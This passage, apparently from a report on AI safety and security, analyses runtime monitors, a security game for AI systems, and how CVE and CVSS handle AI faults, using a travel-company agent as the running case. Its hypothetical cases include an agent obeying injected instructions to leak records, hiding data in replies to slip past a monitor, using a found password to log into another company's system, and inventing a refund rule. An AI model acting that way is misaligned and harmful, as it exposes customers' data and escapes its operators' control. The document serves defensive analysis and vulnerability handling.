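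A trace satisfies the contract if each event passed the checks when it happened. A trace that violates the contract does so at the first event that fails, so for finite traces, satisfying the contract is a safety property in the formal sense. David and colleagues make no claim about infinite traces.

In the worked example, a page on the client's site contains hidden instructions to send the findings to an outsider. The agent tries to send them, but the monitor denies the request because the destination is out of scope.

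The main theorem is that whatever the agent attempts, the resulting trace satisfies the contract. The proof goes one event at a time. An empty trace satisfies any contract. If the monitor denies the next event, the trace doesn't change. If it allows the event, the event has passed all five checks, so the longer trace satisfies the contract too. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's character, so it holds even if the model is confused, hijacked or deliberately trying to break the contract. David and colleagues also checked the core of the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

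The proof is short because the monitor applies exactly the checks that define success. The difficult part is what David and colleagues call the Effect Observability Assumption. It requires that the monitor sees every effect of the relevant types before it happens, that no effect can bypass the monitor, and that the description of each event is accurate and includes all the data flows the contract covers. David and colleagues make whoever installs the system responsible for meeting these requirements, which Lean does not verify. They report no measurements of how well an installed system would meet them.

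They also prove that no program can always tell in advance whether a tool an agent downloads will ever attempt something forbidden. One could build a tool that runs an arbitrary program and attempts the forbidden act only if that program finishes. A method that always gave the right answer about such tools would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever finishes, which no program can solve in general. The monitor avoids this difficulty because it blocks a forbidden act only when the tool attempts it.

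A contract for the travel company's agent would do well on some of the six cases and nothing for the others.

| Case | What the monitor sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | A refund payment | Blocked, if the contract includes the refund terms |
| Prompt injection | An email that carries customer records to an outside address | Blocked, if the event's description says what the email carries or the address is out of scope |
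| Jailbreak | A reply to a customer | Allowed |
| Invented rule | A reply to a customer | Allowed |
| Exceeded authority | A login to the hotel group's system | Blocked, if that system is out of scope |
| Harmful order obeyed | A reply to a customer | Allowed |

The monitor allows the three replies because the contract's events leave out the content of messages. It also could not detect records that the agent had disguised inside an ordinary reply. A company could add a second program that reads the text. David and colleagues recommend something similar but give no guarantee for it, because an attacker can write text that fools it. They also say that their framework does not solve alignment. It controls effects, so a benign agent and a hostile one that produce the same events get the same verdict.

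### A security game for AI systems

Villa and colleagues take their method from cryptography, where researchers define security as a game. An attacker with stated powers pursues a stated goal, and the system is secure if no efficient attacker does much better than some baseline. Villa and colleagues reduce an AI system to two operations, learning a model from data and using the model to produce a result from a prompt and a context, such as the operator's instructions or a tool's output.

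They write *φ* for the test of whether a result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless. *φ*(prompt, context, result) is 1 if the result passes and 0 if it fails. They use it to define two qualities:

- Completeness. With no attacker interfering, the result passes with probability at least *p*.
- Security. An attacker with certain powers tries to make the result fail. The powers may include seeing the model, adding to its training data, choosing what it reads or sending it trial questions.

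The attacker's *advantage* is his probability of success minus (1 − *p*), the rate at which the system might fail without an attack. If *p* is 0.98 and an attacker makes the agent fail 60 per cent of the time, his advantage is 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58. The game excludes trivial wins, such as training the model to believe that elephants can fly and then asking it whether they can.

This arrangement gives a clear answer to the dispute over attackers. The invented refund rule and a successful jailbreak both fail the same test, but the first lowers completeness and the second shows a lack of security, so the customer who asked an honest question need not be treated as an adversary. Villa and colleagues call the first kind of failure a safety problem, and hold that confidentiality, integrity and availability are still the most meaningful way to describe both safety and security. Their version of integrity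 includes preventing incorrect and unreliable responses, so it is as broad as Schneier's. They treat confidentiality and availability as further conditions inside *φ*.

Using one test for everything has drawbacks. When *φ* returns 0, it doesn't show whether the agent leaked a record, told a lie or failed to answer, and the company needs to know which to fix the problem. *φ* also evaluates only one prompt, one context and one result. Villa and colleagues conclude that all problems of confidentiality reduce to making that triple acceptable, but the hotel recommendation that revealed where Ann's former husband was staying seems to be a counterexample, because nobody could find fault with the triple without comparing it with another run.

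The definition of completeness is also a problem, because it requires the system to succeed on questions chosen by *any* efficient algorithm that hasn't seen the model. One such algorithm always sends the jailbreaking customer's stories, which it can do without access to the model. Taken literally, the definition therefore makes completeness depend on the worst questions anyone might send, so *p* isn't the success rate that ordinary customers would experience. To get that rate, a company would have to draw the questions from ordinary customers.

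The largest obstacle is that *φ* is "not implementable", as Villa and colleagues state. In most cryptographic games, a computer can determine who won. For example, if the attacker claims to have forged a signature, anyone can run the verification program on it. But no program can decide in general whether an answer was correct, useful and harmless. The game therefore defines security for an AI system but provides no way to check whether a system has it.

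A minimum success rate for a system can be proved from the success rates of its parts. Suppose one model drafts the agent's replies and another accepts or rejects each draft. If the drafter meets its part of the test with probability *p₁* and the checker judges the other part correctly with probability *p₂*, the pair succeeds with probability *p* ≥ *p₁* + *p₂* − 1. Two models at 0.99 guarantee at least 0.98, but two at 0.70 guarantee only 0.40, so the guarantee is useful only if both models are very reliable. The checker may also have to be about as complex as the drafter.

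### Secret training data and a useful model

Villa and colleagues also claim to prove that a common way of keeping training data confidential fundamentally conflicts with completeness. In the game they use, an attacker supplies all the training examples but one and names two candidates for the last. The developer tosses a coin to choose between the candidates, then trains the model. The attacker inspects the model and guesses which candidate was used. The attacker's advantage is *ε* if the guess is right with probability ½ + *ε*. A small *ε* means that the model reveals almost nothing about any one example.

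Their proof uses a program that learns to tell cats from dogs from *n* labelled pictures. Imagine swapping the labels one picture at a time, so that cats become "dog" and dogs become "cat". Each swap changes one example, so it can shift the chance of any particular answer by at most 2*ε*. After *n* swaps the total shift is at most 2*nε*. But by then every label is reversed, and a program that learned well would have to give the opposite answer. If it is right with probability *p* before and after, its chance of giving the original answer has fallen from *p* to 1 − *p*. So *p* − (1 − *p*) ≤ 2*nε*, which gives

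*p* ≤ ½ + *nε*.

With 10,000 pictures and *ε* = 0.00001, the program can be right at most 60 per cent of the time, which is little better than guessing. With *ε* = 0.0001, the limit is 150 per cent, which does not restrict the program, even though the attacker still guesses right only 50.01 per cent of the time.

The conflict is therefore real at the standard cryptographers normally require, where *ε* must be negligible even after multiplying by *n*. A company may still be able to have both privacy and a working agent, because an agent can learn what a refund request looks like from thousands of emails while depending very little on Ann's. Villa and colleagues call it overkill to treat every training example as secret, and suggest removing private data before training or limiting access to a model trained on it. They describe identifying the private data, which both remedies require, as another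 classification problem for AI.

### What clean tests show

If nobody can prove that an agent follows a rule about what it says, the company can test it. Suppose it runs 3,000 trial conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 0.05 at *p* = 0.001. A rate above roughly 0.1 per cent would therefore produce this result less than one time in twenty, so the company can set its 95 per cent upper bound at 0.1 per cent.

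An upper bound of 0.1 per cent is a fairly weak assurance for a busy system, because it allows up to 1,000 failures in a million conversations. The true rate might be far lower, or even zero, but the trials can't show it. After a large number *n* of trials without a failure, the bound is about 3/*n*, so lowering it to one failure in a million takes around three million such trials.

The calculation is valid only if the trials are independent and resemble the conversations that real customers will have, and if reviewers recognise failures when they occur. A reviewer can check an answer about refunds against the published terms, but she might miss a failure in the advice about the coastal path because she hasn't heard about the landslide.

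The bound does not hold against an attacker, who looks for an input that fails and then uses it every time. If a weakness appears in one ordinary conversation in a million, the 3,000 trials have a 99.7 per cent chance of missing it. Qi and colleagues use the same one-in-a-million figure to explain why safety and security specialists measure risk differently.

People who work on accidents usually want to reduce the average loss over situations that a system is likely to meet. Those who work on security want to reduce the largest loss an adversary can cause. In symbols, for a model *m* and an input *x*, they are solving different problems:

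- average case: choose *m* to minimise E[loss(*m*, *x*)], where *x* comes from a fixed distribution
- worst case: choose *m* to minimise max loss(*m*, *x*), over every *x* that an adversary could supply

Qi and colleagues observe that training a model to refuse harmful requests is an average-case method. The developer collects a large set of such requests and makes the model less likely to comply with requests like them. An attacker can then look for a request unlike any in the set.

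They also say that judgements in security research tend to be binary, because one successful attack designed for a particular defence largely discredits it. If this standard were applied strictly to language models, every model would probably count as insecure, which wouldn't help the travel company choose between two of them. The number of attempts an attack needs is more informative. Villa and colleagues note that if an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, the attacker needs about 1/*p* attempts. A jailbreak with a 1 in 200 chance of working on each message takes about 200 messages, which is trivial for an automated script but difficult for a customer whose account the company suspends after ten suspicious ones. The company can estimate this number for attacks it knows about, but no number of trials without a failure can establish an upper bound that covers attacks nobody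 has invented yet.

### Whether safety belongs to a model

Developers often report such tests as scores for a model. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote Qi and colleagues' paper, and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that these scores cannot show that a model is safe, because safety is not a property of a model. One of their examples is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening something harmful. An email asking an employee to open an attachment before a deadline is ordinary if the attachment is a budget and an attack if it is malware, and the model that writes the email may never see the attachment.

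The argument is strong where harm depends on facts that the model doesn't have, as with the coastal path. This is also a reason to put the defences where those facts are available. A mail system can scan the attachment, and a travel company can subscribe to landslide warnings. Training the model to be more suspicious would mostly make it refuse to write ordinary office mail.

The argument that correct behaviour depends on the deployment is less convincing for tendencies that a model carries from one deployment to another. If a model tends to use any password it finds, a tester can measure that without knowing where the model will be used. The harm the tendency causes does depend on the setting. An agent that can't log in anywhere can't act on it, while one with access to a hospital's systems could do serious damage. A company deploying the model needs to know about both the tendency and the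 access.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim needn't rule out safety as a *security* property, because confidentiality, integrity and availability depend on the setting too. Encrypting a file doesn't keep it confidential if somebody emails the key along with it. Security engineers therefore make claims about a system, under a policy, against an attacker with stated powers. Unlike "This model is safe", the claim "This agent, with these tools, cannot send one customer's booking to another, even if a stranger writes its incoming mail" has that form, and an engineer could try to prove or break it.

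## How the choice affects vulnerability reports and severity scores

Someone who breaks such a claim, for instance by getting the travel company's agent to send one customer's booking to another, may report the fault. The recipient has to decide whether it is a security vulnerability and how severe it is. The standard tools for both decisions rely on the triad, so the meaning of "integrity" can determine whether the report goes to a security engineer, a separate safety team or nobody.

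### The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives identifiers, such as CVE-2024-3303, to publicly disclosed vulnerabilities so that suppliers, researchers and customers know they are discussing the same fault. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the identifiers, and a product's authority is often the company that makes it. The current rules, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026.

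The rules define a vulnerability in two parts. The first covers weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, "causing a negative impact to confidentiality, integrity, or availability". The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Only a semicolon joins them, so it is unclear whether a fault has to meet both. The rules' examples of a security impact end with "another violation of security policy", which suggests that breaking a policy can be enough.

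Numbering authorities define vulnerabilities differently. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE Criteria*, which cover software for the Erlang programming platform, require both an impact on the triad and a violation of the intended security model. Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability* quotes an older version of the CVE definition that mentions only the triad.

A jailbreak meets the part about the triad only if somebody counts the broken refusal as a loss of integrity, or the dangerous instructions as a leak. It fits the part about policy better, because a developer that publishes rules for its model has an explicit policy, and training a model to refuse something suggests an implicit one. But the policy has to be a *security* policy, and a rule against helping people make weapons protects the public more than it protects the system.

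Under another rule, the ability to get past "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Trained refusals are not quite detection or exploit mitigation, but they are imperfect, and a numbering authority could easily apply the same reasoning to the jailbreak that gets past them.

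The rules do give some guidance on the backdoor, since an authority may treat a product as having a vulnerability if someone has modified it to become malicious. They also advise against assigning identifiers to vulnerabilities in products that were never publicly available. A fault found only in the travel company's own agent might therefore get no identifier, however serious it was. If the company had bought the agent from a supplier that sells it widely, the same fault could easily qualify for one.

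### Faults in models and faults in applications

The catalogue of software weaknesses that CVE records draw on already includes an entry for prompt injection. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows 29 CVE records that cite the entry. One of them, CVE-2024-3303, describes a prompt injection that could expose the contents of a private issue in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. CIRCL credits a researcher who reported it through GitLab's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding faults. The case closely resembles the hostile email to the travel company, because untrusted text could lead an AI feature to reveal data the attacker had no right to see.

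In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA argues against extending CVE identifiers to the models themselves. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written web form. An attacker can use the form to extract data one bit at a time while the database works as designed, so the fault is in the form. Similarly, NVIDIA argues, a jailbroken model "applies its parameters as trained", and the fault lies in the application that didn't detect or limit the hostile input.

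The comparison works better for the prompt injection than for the jailbreak. The travel company can stop its agent from sending records to strangers, whatever the model does. But a model always outputs what its weights compute, so by NVIDIA's standard no model can fail, even if its developer intended it to refuse. NVIDIA also cites only the triad part of the CVE definition.

NVIDIA's practical argument is stronger. An identifier is useful if it helps people find and fix a particular fault, but every model is open to adversarial prompts, so an identifier for that weakness wouldn't single out a particular fault. NVIDIA makes one exception, for deliberately poisoned training data that implants a backdoor, because the compromised weights are a specific file that people can track and replace.

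The CVE rules include a test that could give different results from NVIDIA's division. When a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, the number of identifiers depends on whether there is a secure way to use that functionality. If there is, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier; otherwise, the authority must assign a single identifier. A researcher who believes that nobody can safely let a particular model act on mail from strangers could therefore argue for one identifier covering every agent built that way. NVIDIA's position depends on application developers having a secure option.

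The CVE Program has discussed these questions without writing specific answers into its rules. According to *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security vendor Zafran, the programme formed an AI working group in August 2024. The *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) record that by October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook on when faults in AI systems should get identifiers. It focused on prompt injection and on faults that let a model file run hidden code when software loads it. The group, like NVIDIA, thought that most issues arise in applications of models.

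The August 2026 rules don't incorporate any such criteria. They do forbid a numbering authority to base its decision solely on the type of technology, so it can't reject a report just because it concerns an AI model. The programme has recently focused mainly on faults that AI *finds*. More than 700 people registered for a forum on that subject in July 2026. The notes by the CVE Program (2026) mention prompt attacks only in participants' survey replies. The forum reached no clear consensus on wider changes to the programme.

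### Three of the six cases on the severity scale

Once a company accepts a fault as a vulnerability, it usually scores the fault's severity from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the system, currently at version 4.0. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), warns that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk".

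CVSS version 4.0 has eleven base metrics. Five describe how easy the attack is, and six record losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack affects. The metric values place the vulnerability in one of 270 groups that experts ranked by severity, and its position within the group slightly adjusts the score. If all six impact metrics are "none", the score is 0.0, however easy the attack is.

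The table gives severity scores for the prompt injection, the jailbreak and the exceeded authority. The agent and the travel company's systems count as the vulnerable system, and the hotel group's systems count as another system. The scores leave out threat information and local conditions, which a company can add later.

| Base metric | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Exceeded authority |
|---|---|---|---|
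| Attack vector | Network | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low | Low |
| Attack requirements | None | None | None |
| Privileges required | None | None | Low |
| User interaction | None | None | None |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | High | None | None |
| Integrity, vulnerable system | None | None, low or high | None |
| Availability, vulnerable system | None | None | None |
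| Confidentiality, other systems | None | None | None |
| Integrity, other systems | None | None | High |
| Availability, other systems | None | None | None |
| Score | 8.7 | 0.0, 6.9 or 8.7 | 6.3 |

The prompt injection is easy to score because anyone can send the email, no human has to click on anything, and other customers' records reach an outsider. Also counting the agent's manipulated behaviour as a low loss of integrity raises the score only from 8.7 to 8.8, so the dispute about integrity hardly affects the result.

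The jailbreak's score depends almost entirely on this choice, even though the customer's messages and the agent's answers are the same in every case. If a harmful answer affects none of the three properties, the score is 0.0, which CVSS labels "none". If it counts as a low loss of integrity, the score is 6.9, at the top of the medium band. If it counts as a high loss, the score is 8.7, the same as for the stolen customer records. Scoring the instructions as a leak gives the same numbers, because CVSS gives equal scores to a confidentiality loss alone and an integrity loss alone of the same size.

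Choosing between "low" and "high" is also awkward. CVSS bases these levels largely on how much data an attacker can change and how serious the result is, and the customer changed no data. A scorer who still wants to record an integrity loss has to rate the loss by how dangerous the answer is.

Attack complexity is a smaller source of uncertainty. It rises to high when an attacker has to evade a security safeguard, and a scorer could count the trained refusals as one. The possible scores would then be 0.0, 6.3 and 8.2. But if the refusals are what failed, it seems wrong to lower the score because an attacker had to get past them.

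The exceeded authority doesn't fit the form well, because the metrics describe what an attacker needs and nobody attacked the agent. The table treats the manager as the attacker, with the low privileges of someone allowed to give the agent tasks. The falsified approvals then count as a high loss of integrity in another system, which gives a score of 6.3.

The hotel group could reasonably score the event as an attack on its own system. The score would then be 7.1 if the password counts as a privilege the intruder already had, and 8.7 if it doesn't. So the score depends on who assigns it, even though everybody agrees that the hotel group's records lost their integrity.

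### What the safety metric does to a score

CVSS 4.0 has two ways to record danger to people. The simpler one is the optional Safety metric in the supplemental group, which a product's supplier can fill in. Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation for a scoring program that reproduces parts of the official text, links the metric to systems whose intended use or purpose relates to safety. The maker of a pressure controller might well use it, but the maker of an inbox assistant probably wouldn't.

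FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* states that supplemental metrics "do not modify the final score" and serve only as extra information. A supplier can therefore flag that a fault could injure people without changing the published score. Each customer decides whether and how to act on the flag.

The other way does change the score. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0*, an overview of the changes in that version, lists a separate safety assessment by the consumer, the organisation that uses the product. When the consumer adjusts the score to its own environment, it can enter "safety" as the value for lost integrity or availability in other systems. The security company Rapid7 (2023) describes this option as covering exploitation that may result in "injuries or worse".

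If the travel company entered that value for integrity in the jailbreak case and left every other impact at "none", the score would rise from 0.0 to 8.9. A company worried about what the customer will do with the instructions could justify the higher score. Another company could keep the score at zero because any injury would come from the customer's later choices.

Even here, the formula counts danger to people only as a kind of integrity or availability impact, so someone who thinks a harmful answer affects neither has nowhere else to record the danger. FIRST has included safety in the score without giving it a separate impact metric alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability, unlike the proposals to add safety as a fourth property.

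### Which reports developers accept

Developers also decide which reports their security staff handle. OpenAI (2025) limits its CVE assignment policy to technical vulnerabilities that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data and distributed software. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations (invented statements such as the sixty-day rule) and policy bypasses, which OpenAI encourages people to report through dedicated safety channels.

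OpenAI calls these excluded problems "AI model safety vulnerabilities", so it doesn't deny that they are weaknesses. It excludes both deliberate jailbreaks and unintentional mistakes, which a division by intent would separate. The policy gives no separate argument for the exclusion, and the triad requirement supports it only under the narrower meaning of integrity. Under Bruce Schneier's broader meaning, a hallucination could compromise the integrity of an OpenAI system.

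Reporters can expect different treatment depending on whether their report is classed as security or safety. For security reports, OpenAI aims to acknowledge receipt within three business days and offers public credit on request. Reports made through its bug bounty programme may also earn money. The CVE policy makes no such commitments for safety reports, which go through other channels with their own terms.

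OpenAI can treat a fault as a security vulnerability without giving it a CVE identifier. It generally reserves these identifiers for software that it distributes, not services that it hosts. If the hostile email had exploited a hosted service, the leak of customer records would meet the triad requirement, but OpenAI might fix the fault without publishing a CVE record. Identifiers matter most when customers have to install a fix themselves. A fault without one can still be serious, since a hosted service may hold the data of many customers.

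These policies treat the main AI faults as follows:

| Fault | OpenAI | NVIDIA | GitLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that exposes private data | Security, if it compromises data | Fault of the application, which may get an identifier | Accepted through its bug bounty and given an identifier |
| Jailbreak | Safety channel | Expected behaviour of the model, for the application to limit | No example |
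| Planted backdoor | Security, if it compromises a covered system | Possible exception, though often better handled as a supply chain problem | No example |
| Invented statement | Safety channel | A model's statistical behaviour, not a vulnerability | No example |

GitLab's column is based on a single case, so it shows only that a bounty programme can treat prompt injection as an ordinary security fault when there is a clear loss of data. In its article, NVIDIA makes an argument about identifiers but does not list what its own bounty or reporting staff will accept.

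OpenAI's exclusion of jailbreaks is not necessarily final. Under the CVE rules, if the most appropriate numbering authority has announced in advance that it won't assign an identifier to a publicly disclosed vulnerability, an organisation above it in the programme, called a Root, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root decides one does, it directs another authority to assign the identifier. Someone who has published a jailbreak could try this route, but the dispute would again be over whether the jailbreak meets the two parts of the definition.

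### What practitioners gain and lose

If a security team counts harmful behaviour as a loss of integrity, the report gets a severity score, perhaps an identifier, and someone responsible for it. The team can use its existing procedures, and other companies that run the same product can learn of the fault. Zafran argues that AI faults take longer to fix after discovery because they lack such identifiers. Zafran sells security products, but its argument is plausible where several companies depend on one model and only one has seen the failure.

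Extending the definitions to cover AI behaviour would give security staff more work of a kind they may not do well. An engineer can fix the code that causes a buffer overflow and close the report, but a jailbreak may still work after someone changes a few words, and it is hard to say whether the changed version is a new vulnerability. Judging the model's answer may also require a chemist or a lawyer. Participants in the CVE Program's forum reported volumes of vulnerability reports at least ten times higher than before, including ordinary bugs framed as vulnerabilities. Adding every bad chatbot answer to those reports could delay fixing faults that expose data today.

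A separate category for safety or misuse, like the one NIST uses for misuse, sends reports to people who know how to judge them. It also lets a developer collect jailbreaks without first agreeing on what integrity means. The developer can set its own priorities, ranking a jailbreak that produces a widely available recipe below one that reveals a serious new hazard. The drawback is that the weakness gets no shared identifier, so the travel company may not learn that the model behind its agent is affected unless the developer passes the information on. Zafran mentions the AI Vulnerability Database, which is building a taxonomy of AI failures, but an entry there doesn't oblige a supplier to act.

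The greater danger is that neither team fixes the fault. Suppose the hostile email makes the agent insult the next customer instead of forwarding records. The security team would see no lost data and score the fault 0.0. The model's developer would regard it as the travel company's problem, because an attacker caused it by exploiting the company's application. Both could defend their decision under their own definitions.

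The exceeded authority could likewise go unreported if the hotel group never noticed the login. There was no attacker to report and no forbidden text to send to a safety channel. An employee who did notice might not realize that a program using a password for a legitimate task was a security issue.

A company can reduce this risk by giving staff and customers one place to report any surprising behaviour and classifying it afterwards. Similarly, under the CVE rules, an authority that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning an identifier, so that people can discuss the "Vulnerability-like" issue. If a consensus then develops, the programme must consider changing its rules.

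A single intake point still wouldn't do much about the company's order to offer customers only vouchers, because the staff who read the reports work for that company. The customers could complain to a consumer regulator, but only if they knew their rights.
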